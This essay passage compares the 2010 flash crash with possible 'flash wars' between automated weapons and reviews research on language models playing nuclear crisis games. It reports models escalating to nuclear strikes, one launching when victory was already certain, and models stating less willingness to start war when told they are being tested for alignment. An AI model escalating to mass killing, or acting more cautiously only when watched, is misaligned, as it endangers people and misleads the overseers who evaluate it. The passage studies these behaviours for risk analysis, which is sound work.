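Suppose a trading program earns $1 million on 99 days out of 100 and loses $150 million on the other. It loses about $510,000 a day on average, so a sensible firm won't run it. If the firm expects somebody else to bear any loss above $50 million, the same program earns the firm an average of $490,000 a day, which gives it a reason to run the program even though the overall average loss hasn't changed.

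The best evidence that expecting a rescue encourages risk-taking comes from banks. Gropp, Gründl and Güttler (2014) found that German savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers after learning in 2001 that they would lose their state guarantees. Dam and Koetter (2012) estimated that a large increase in a German bank's expectation of rescue raised its chance of serious distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

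There is much less evidence on halts and cancelled trades. Investors who expect a halt may sell early, and in May 2010 some firms were reluctant to buy because the exchanges might cancel their purchases. Neither shows that traders run riskier programs because they feel protected. A halt doesn't pay anyone's losses, so it should encourage risk less than a rescue does. The nickel cancellation of 2022 came closer to a rescue, since it spared traders who had bet on a falling price from losses.

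Cryptocurrency traders have fewer protections than stock traders, yet some borrow far more. This suggests that the prospect of losing everything is not enough to make everyone careful. But cryptocurrency markets probably attract people who like risk, so we can't tell from this how protection would change a particular trader's behaviour.

### The fear of being second

Schelling also gave the classic account of how permanent loss can make rivals more dangerous. An armed homeowner meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he fears the other will, and each knows the other is afraid. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could multiply a small chance of attack even between two rational opponents.

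A simple calculation shows how danger from a rival could multiply the risk of attack. Suppose each of two states has a 10 percent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and each percentage point of danger from its rival adds half a point to that chance. The first 10 points add 5, those 5 add 2.5, and so on, until each state has a 20 percent chance of attacking. If each point added 0.9 of a point instead, each state's chance would reach 100 percent.

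How strongly a state reacts to its rival should depend on what a surprise attack would destroy. Suppose a state is warned of an attack and must either strike at once or wait to find out whether the warning is true. The invented numbers below show the damage to that state, so lower is better.

| | The attack is real | The alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Strike at once | 60 | 100 |
| Wait, with forces that can survive an attack | 70 | 0 |
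| Wait, with forces that an attack would destroy | 100 | 0 |

A state whose forces can survive an attack does better to wait unless it is more than 91 percent sure that the attack is real. If its forces are vulnerable, the threshold falls to 71 percent. If the enemy could also conquer the state once its forces were gone, so that waiting through a real attack meant a loss of 400 instead of 100, the state would do better to strike once it was more than 23 percent sure. At 50 percent, the first two states would wait and the third would start a war, although all three face the same alarm and would lose the same amount by acting on a false one.

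Schelling concluded in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that forces able to survive an attack reduce the danger of accidental and pre-emptive war. Submarines do this well because a country that can retaliate from under the sea doesn't have to act on a doubtful warning. This also lowers its rival's risk of facing a hasty launch. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), Schelling argues that enemies can therefore cooperate against surprise attack without giving up their own military interests. The superpowers did so in several treaties, but the last one limiting American and Russian warheads, New START, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz).

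Cyber weapons may be harder to stabilise this way. A hacker who has secretly entered a rival's network can lose that access as soon as the rival discovers it, so the hacker is under pressure to use it early. Drones are easier to replace than trained pilots, but replacements are little help to a state if they would arrive after it had lost the fight.

History suggests that governments usually resist the temptation to strike first. In 1995, the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for wars since 1816 that began mainly because one side expected an imminent attack. He found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The pressure to strike first can be real, as in 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in a single morning. But governments also worry about looking like the aggressor and losing allies, and they normally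 have days or weeks to decide.

### Do wars start by accident?

Some historians doubt that accidental wars happen at all. Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that leaders go to war deliberately because they expect to gain more from it than from peace, though they are often badly wrong about the outcome.

The usual counterexample is 1914, when mobilisation plans supposedly dragged Europe into a war its leaders had not chosen. Marc Trachtenberg disputed this in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), arguing that the leaders understood general mobilisation would mean war. Tsar Nicholas II briefly cancelled Russia's mobilisation, which fits Trachtenberg's view because it suggests the Tsar knew what the order would lead to.

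Scott Sagan reached a more worrying conclusion from the records of American nuclear forces. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes an incident during the Cuban missile crisis in which a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them.

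Blainey could reply that none of Sagan's cases led to war. They show that safeguards fail more often than officials admit, but someone noticed each mistake in time, so they don't show how often a mistake would lead to war. Schelling takes a position between the two. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he wrote that a nation could enter a major war "somewhat inadvertently", because a hurried decision may depend on faulty information or on who happens to be in the room.

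Automated weapons make Blainey's argument less reassuring. Leaders may rarely go to war without deciding to, but two automated systems could exchange fire before any leader had decided anything. Governments would still have to choose whether to continue, and Pakistan's restraint in 2022 shows that they can choose not to. Stopping would be much harder if the first exchange had killed thousands of people or destroyed weapons a state needed for its defence.

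### Would AI systems share human caution?

A program that fires automatically has only the caution its designers gave it. Language models are more likely to advise commanders than to fire weapons, but their advice could still make a war more or less likely. Researchers have therefore asked them to play national leaders in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which all five models tended to escalate, but those models are now several generations old.

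Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three models that newer ones have since overtaken: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

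At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Eight of the 30 actions involved a concession, and no model chose any of them. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This resembles the logic of striking before it is too late, because a side that is losing as the deadline approaches gains nothing by waiting.

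The models showed some restraint at the top of the scale. They reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne includes these accidents in GPT-5.2's totals in one chart without saying so.

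A more serious problem is that the rules rewarded escalation. Whichever side took the more forceful action in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the rules counted a game as mutual destruction only if both launched all-out war in the same turn. Payne's models could often use nuclear weapons and win, whereas leaders in deterrence theory are careful because they expect to lose everything even if they strike first.

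League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result with a different game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, AI players played out a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons, and used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so it is unclear which difference from Payne's game mattered. But their result suggests that much of the aggression may come from the goals people set.

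The models' training data may matter as well. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published work on nuclear strategy covers threats much more than accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on these texts would have encountered little of the doubt that officials express in private.

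Models look more cautious, but not very reliable, when researchers ask for a single decision instead of a whole game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and a list of options. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and neither in others, which an official who asked only once could not know.

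### Fear, greed and conscience

Two other experiments help separate the reasons a model might attack or hold back. Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closest to testing Schelling's reciprocal fear. Two copies of a model repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The victim can never retaliate, which rules out strategies like Tit for Tat.

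War broke out in 65 percent of the games, almost always in the first round. Many of the models' written explanations described attacking first as a precaution. When the models could exchange messages, the share of games ending in war fell to 42.5 percent, even though their promises weren't binding. When they knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. However, the rules made attacking a peaceful rival the best outcome, so a model could attack for gain as well as for protection. A fairer test of Schelling's idea would make peace the best outcome for both sides.

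*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The models were instructed to win. In one version, the country was certain to win without a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 still launched one in all 30 English-language runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Deterrence can't explain Opus's restraint, because there was no threat of retaliation.

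A related model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed more restraint when it reasoned in Japanese than in English. In the same version of the game, it launched in 93 percent of runs when Touchent told it to reason in English, but in 37 percent when he gave it the same English prompt and told it to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned the moral harm of killing millions of people, which the prompt had not raised. A human general's caution probably wouldn't vary so much with the language he was thinking in.

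In all these experiments, nothing is irreversible for the model, which can destroy a country and then start a new game. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* quotes the nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao, who suspects that models "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them". But human players lose nothing real in a wargame either, so the fairest comparison is with people playing the same game. Jensen and colleagues cite one such study, which simulated a US-China crisis without nuclear options and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

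Models may also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including several released in 2026, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The average was 20.7. Adding one sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values lowered the average to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. A defence ministry that tested a model openly before adopting it could therefore overestimate how cautious the model would be in a real crisis.

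## How far does the market evidence carry over?

A defence ministry that relies on an open test assumes that a model will behave in a crisis as it did in the test. Writers who treat the flash crash as a warning about war similarly assume that automated weapons would affect one another as trading programs did. Philosophers call this extrapolation, which means using a result from one setting to support a conclusion about another that may differ in important ways.

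### When does a result travel?

Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is one of the main accounts of how to apply findings from one setting to another. His method is to trace the chain of causes in the setting we can study, then compare the two settings at the stages where they are most likely to differ. A central example is aflatoxin, a poison that some moulds produce. It caused liver cancer in laboratory animals, though the effect varied between species. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them carried hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Researchers therefore compared how animals and people break the poison down. In *Comparative process tracing*, her review of the book, Russo (2009) notes that the rat was the closest match but that significant differences remained.

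Anyone who knew enough to compare every step from aflatoxin to cancer in rats and people would not need the rats. Philosophers call this the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that Steel avoids this circle by looking for a bottleneck, a late stage through which any effect has to pass. If the poison does the same thing at the bottleneck in rats and people, differences at earlier stages evidently didn't matter.

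A flash war also requires attacks that no person has to approve. If people on either side had to approve every attack, the fight could still escalate, but no faster than they could decide. This requirement is already partly met. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that air and missile defences have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s, though armed forces have rarely used them in combat. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2014 leak about MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency system for automatically detecting and blocking cyberattacks that might later have struck back automatically too. These examples show that some weapons could be part of a spiral, but not that a spiral would start.

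No flash war has happened, which makes the extrapolation harder. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and some had cancer, so researchers were explaining something they had observed. Khosrowi contrasts this with predicting the effect of something nobody has tried. For example, free mosquito nets might reduce malaria in one region, but people in another might use them for fishing. Researchers can't learn this from the second region's malaria figures before anyone there has a net. Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the causal chain instead, such as by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents what they would do with a net. The Patriot accidents in Iraq are partial evidence of this kind, because they show how one automated weapon fails but not how two rival ones interact.

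*Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright, 2012) uses the term "support factors" for the other conditions that must be in place for a cause to have its effect. A programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu reduced malnutrition by giving young children extra food and teaching their mothers about nutrition. Bangladesh copied it with little success. Families there often gave a child the project's food instead of the usual meals, which went to someone else. Men did the shopping, and some mothers lived with a mother-in-law who ran the household, so teaching the mothers had less effect.

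Runaway trading also depends on certain conditions. The programs act without waiting for a person, they react to one another, their combined reactions are larger than the original disturbance, and they are in contact all day. Two states' cyber defences might meet all these conditions, but the states' ships and drones are seldom within range of each other, so an error has fewer chances to set off a reply.

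A trading halt is what Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, call a derailer, something that stops a cause from producing its effect. The programme did less in Bangladesh because it lacked support factors, the conditions it needed to work. Rival states lack a derailer, which is no reason to expect less damage between them than in markets. If the support factors for that damage are present, the absence of trading halts, the difference critics of the comparison mention most often, makes the warning more serious.

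Steel's method can show that aflatoxin causes some cancer in people, but not how much. It also assumes, as Russo explains, that the cause doesn't have opposite effects in the setting where researchers studied it. Trading programs violate this assumption, because the market makers that withdraw in a crash steady prices on most other days. The market record therefore supports the claim that automated rivals can start a spiral in some conditions, but not the broader claim that automation makes rivalry less stable overall.

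### Damage in five stages

To see which evidence can travel, it helps to divide the expected damage into stages. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, does this in words for several AI risks, following each from its source to the final harm and comparing it with a historical precedent. For a spiral between automated rivals, the expected damage per year is

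D = n × a × (1 − c) × L × (1 − r)

Here *n* is the number of triggering errors per year, *a* is the chance that the rivals' systems amplify an error into a spiral, and *c* is the chance that something then contains the spiral. *L* is the average loss from an uncontained spiral before any recovery, and *r* is the share of that loss that the victims get back. The numbers below are invented.

| | With backstops | Without backstops |
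|---|---|---|
| Triggering errors per year (n) | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of amplification (a) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of escaping containment (1 − c) | 0.05 | 1 |
| Loss per escaped spiral (L) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Share never recovered (1 − r) | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Expected damage per year (D)** | **$50 million** | **$10 billion** |

Removing both backstops multiplies the damage by 200, because every spiral escapes instead of one in 20, and the victims lose everything instead of a tenth. To bring the damage back to $50 million, triggering errors would have to fall from 100 a year to one every two years, or the chance of amplification from one in ten to one in 2,000.

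This assumes the other stages stay the same. Rivals without backstops might be more careful, or they might strike earlier for fear of being second, and either would change *n* and *a*.

The figure of 200 also depends heavily on the values chosen for *c* and *r*. The next table shows how much the damage grows when both backstops disappear, for different starting values.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
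|---|---|---|---|
| **c = 0.5** | 2 times | 4 times | 20 times |
| **c = 0.95** | 20 times | 40 times | 200 times |
| **c = 0.99** | 100 times | 200 times | 1,000 times |

Raising *c* from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the share of escaping spirals from 5 percent to 1 percent. Losing the backstop would then multiply the harm by 100 instead of 20. When *c* is close to 1, a small error in estimating it therefore causes a large error in predicting what happens without the backstop.

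For real markets, an *r* of 0.9 is probably far too high if it counts only what officials restore. On 6 May 2010, the exchanges cancelled trades in shares worth about $200 million, while investors traded some $56 billion of shares between 2:40 and 3 p.m. If sellers of the other shares received just 1 percent too little on average, they lost about $560 million, and the cancellations restored only about a quarter of the total losses. With *c* at 0.95, losing both backstops would then multiply the damage by about 27 instead of 200.

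States also have some ways to contain a spiral already, such as phone lines and mediators. If these contained half of the spirals between states, the damage without backstops in the first table would be $5 billion instead of $10 billion. Half is a generous assumption for a cyber conflict that could be over in minutes.

Markets are most informative about *a*, the chance of amplification, because feedback between programs comes from how they react to each other, and an exchange's backstops mostly act after that feedback has begun. Even so, the chance in a market is not the same as the chance between two armies. The market values of *c* and *r* are less informative because they depend on exchanges, clearinghouses and buyers that states do not have.

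The loss, *L*, can't simply carry over, because a missile destroys what it hits and deaths have no agreed price. Even if deaths had a price, the average loss from a clash between states could depend almost entirely on very rare wars.

Suppose 999 out of 1,000 escaped spirals between states cost $100 million each and the other one becomes a major war that costs $1 trillion. The average cost is about $1.1 billion, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the war. A historian with records of 100 such spirals would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no major war. In that case she would estimate the average at $100 million, about one-eleventh of the true average. She couldn't correct that estimate with data from market crashes, because they contain no information about how often a clash between states becomes a major war.

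### What the record of protected markets hides

Even within markets, the stages are hard to separate, because the damage from crashes on a protected exchange reflects all of them multiplied together. Very different markets can therefore have the same record of damage. Both of these invented markets lose $1 billion per escaped spiral and recover nine-tenths of it.

| | Market X | Market Y |
|---|---|---|
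| Amplified errors per year (n × a) | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of containment (c) | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Escaped spirals per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Damage with backstops | $50 million | $50 million |
| Damage without backstops | $10 billion | $1 billion |

Suppose two markets, X and Y, have the same number of crashes at the same cost. In X, spirals are common and the exchange stops nearly all of them, while in Y they are rare and the exchange stops half. If neither exchange intervened, X would have ten times as many crashes as Y. An observer who saw only the crashes and their cost couldn't tell which market they were looking at, so they couldn't predict how many crashes there would be without protection.

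Exchanges record halts, but the count doesn't show how many of them stopped a spiral. Many halts follow real bad news, and some falls would have ended by themselves. According to Scharre's 2016 CNAS report, rapid price drops set off a handful of circuit breakers in US markets on an average day, or perhaps 1,000 a year. Suppose one damaging crash also gets through each year. If every halt stopped a spiral, halts would contain 99.9 percent of spirals, and there would be about 1,000 times as many damaging crashes without them. If only one halt in 100 stopped a spiral, halts would contain ten out of 11, and there would be only 11 times as many crashes without them.

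A better estimate of *c* requires comparing similar falls with and without a halt. The comparison of futures with shares on 6 May 2010 was inconclusive. The other source of evidence is markets without a common halt. Sterling's quick recovery in 2016 suggests that buyers do more to contain a fall, and halts do less, than the exchanges' own accounts imply.

That finding makes the lack of a halt look less important for markets, but not for states. Bargain hunters can reverse a falling price even without a halt, but nothing plays their role when automated weapons escalate against each other. Leaders who fear a wider war may well try to stop the escalation, but their fear has no effect on the programs until somebody intervenes. So although unprotected markets resemble rival states more closely than the New York Stock Exchange does, evidence from them probably still understates the danger of having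 no backstop between states.

### Two opposite mistakes

The 2010 crash would have looked very different without buyers, a trading pause and cancelled trades, so the market's quick recovery does not show that automated systems correct themselves. Using that recovery to reassure states assumes they have the market's means of containment and recovery, the two stages at which states differ most from markets.

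The number of accidents depends on how many chances there are for one, so it would be the opposite mistake to conclude that states with automated weapons would have accidents about as often as markets crash. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties within reach of up to 60 Patriot batteries. Scharre's report points out that this gave the batteries millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, and they shot down two. An error rate that low would be harmless in a weapon that was seldom near friendly aircraft.

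Suppose one in every 100 million interactions between rival systems produces a triggering error. A market with 10 billion interactions a year has 100 such errors. Two navies whose automated weapons come into contact a million times a year have one error per century. Their *n* is 10,000 times smaller than the market's, which more than offsets the 200-fold effect of losing both backstops, as long as the loss per spiral is the same. Two states whose cyber defences probe each other constantly could have as many interactions as the market, so this difference might disappear for them.

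Each mistake comes from attributing to automation a result that depended on every stage in the market. Correcting only one can make the estimate worse. Adjusting for missing backstops but not for fewer encounters will exaggerate the danger, and doing the reverse will understate it.

### Three versions of the warning

Scharre's version of the argument meets this test best. In his 2016 CNAS report, he uses the flash crash to show that competing programs can interact in ways nobody planned, which is a claim about amplification. He then points out that war, unlike the market, has no arbiter, so he doesn't assume that a war would be contained as the crash was. He also reports that the causes of the crash were in dispute, and he supports his argument with military accidents, as Khosrowi's advice would suggest.

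His shorter versions are less careful. In Foreign Policy (2018), he wrote that regulators had "managed these risks" with circuit breakers, although his own report had noted that small flash crashes continued after regulators acted. Overstating what the breakers achieved makes their absence from the battlefield seem more decisive than the evidence shows. But his main conclusion, that armed forces should build their own fail-safes, requires only that a spiral be possible, and the market evidence supports that possibility.

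Hendrycks and colleagues don't draw false reassurance from the market's quick recovery, because they treat it as a difference from war. They also write only that a spiral "could" happen. They are less precise about the crash, which they present as an example of how quickly an error in an automated system can escalate. The fund company's selling program did what its owner had told it to do, so counting only malfunctions would leave triggers of that kind out of *n*.

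They also call the crash a financial catastrophe in which a trillion dollars of stock value vanished. Investors who kept their shares lost almost nothing once prices recovered. If sellers received 1 percent too little on average, they lost under $1 billion that afternoon. Even at 5 percent, they would have lost about $3 billion, and buyers gained most of that. The trillion-dollar figure is a poor measure of *L* even for markets, and the argument about war would be just as strong without it.

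Brown, Gould and Hamilton, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, make the boldest inference, that if a crash can happen in a tightly regulated market, a flash war could break out "even more rapidly" on an unpredictable battlefield. This would follow if regulation made amplification less likely and markets were otherwise no more prone to it than battlefields. But the rules of 2010 did little to prevent amplification. A spiral can also develop faster in a market than in most kinds of fighting, because markets have thousands of programs in constant contact, while missiles take minutes to arrive. The inference is reasonable for cyber conflict but weak for nearly every other kind.

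Their comparison of incentives is stronger. Selling in a falling market can be sensible for each trader and harmful for all of them together, and they see the same problem in a military system designed only to win the battle. This is the kind of shared mechanism one looks for with Steel's method. Their proposed remedy, a circuit breaker, relies on the stage that transfers worst, because it needs central control, which they concede combat lacks. They sensibly suggest that the Pentagon test the idea in simulations first, since market experience isn't enough to tell whether it would work.

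### Should the comparison be dropped?

The extrapolator's circle gives critics a good reason to drop the market evidence. Finding out whether two states' systems would amplify an error requires knowing how each responds to the other. Anyone who knew that could simulate the pair directly and would learn nothing more from share prices. If nobody can know it, market data won't reveal it either. The digital rights group EFF (2018) warned that interactions between opposing nations' military systems would be impossible to model, which would leave *a* unknown however much we learned about trading.

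Cartwright (2011) argues that many causal connections depend on "intimate, complex interactions" among all the factors present, so nobody can isolate one factor's role and apply it elsewhere. If the flash crash required the combination of a large selling program, missing buyers and exchanges with different rules, "automated rivals" may be the wrong description of its cause.

The comparison also leaves out how armed forces work. *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018), by CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, argued that common fears about autonomous weapons ignore the larger process through which militaries decide to use force. It judged the feared risks to be low, though partly because the technology was limited at the time. Unlike a trading program, which can place its next trade without anyone's permission, a weapon usually operates under orders about where and when it may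 fire. A critic could add that the flash crash draws attention to circuit breakers, the remedy least available to states, and away from slower accidents that begin with bad information.

This is a strong case against borrowing any number from markets, but a weaker one against borrowing the arithmetic. Cartwright herself gives an example of a result that applies in very different settings. Galileo could measure gravity with balls on a slope, and a century later Euler could use the same constant for cannonballs. Similarly, the bookshop's rule about multipliers applies to any two programs that respond in proportion to each other, including ones that attack networks. Steel's critic Francesco Guala also suggests, in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, that some extrapolations may not require tracing the whole mechanism. We still need evidence about real weapons to know whether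 they respond in proportion, and with what multipliers.

Even if markets and war have very little in common, the bookshop and the flash crash show that programs can follow their instructions and still produce results that none of their owners wanted. A defence ministry therefore can't assume that its system and a rival's will be safe together just because each passes every test. The ministry may still be right about its own weapons, but it would need evidence of how they behave against the rival's.
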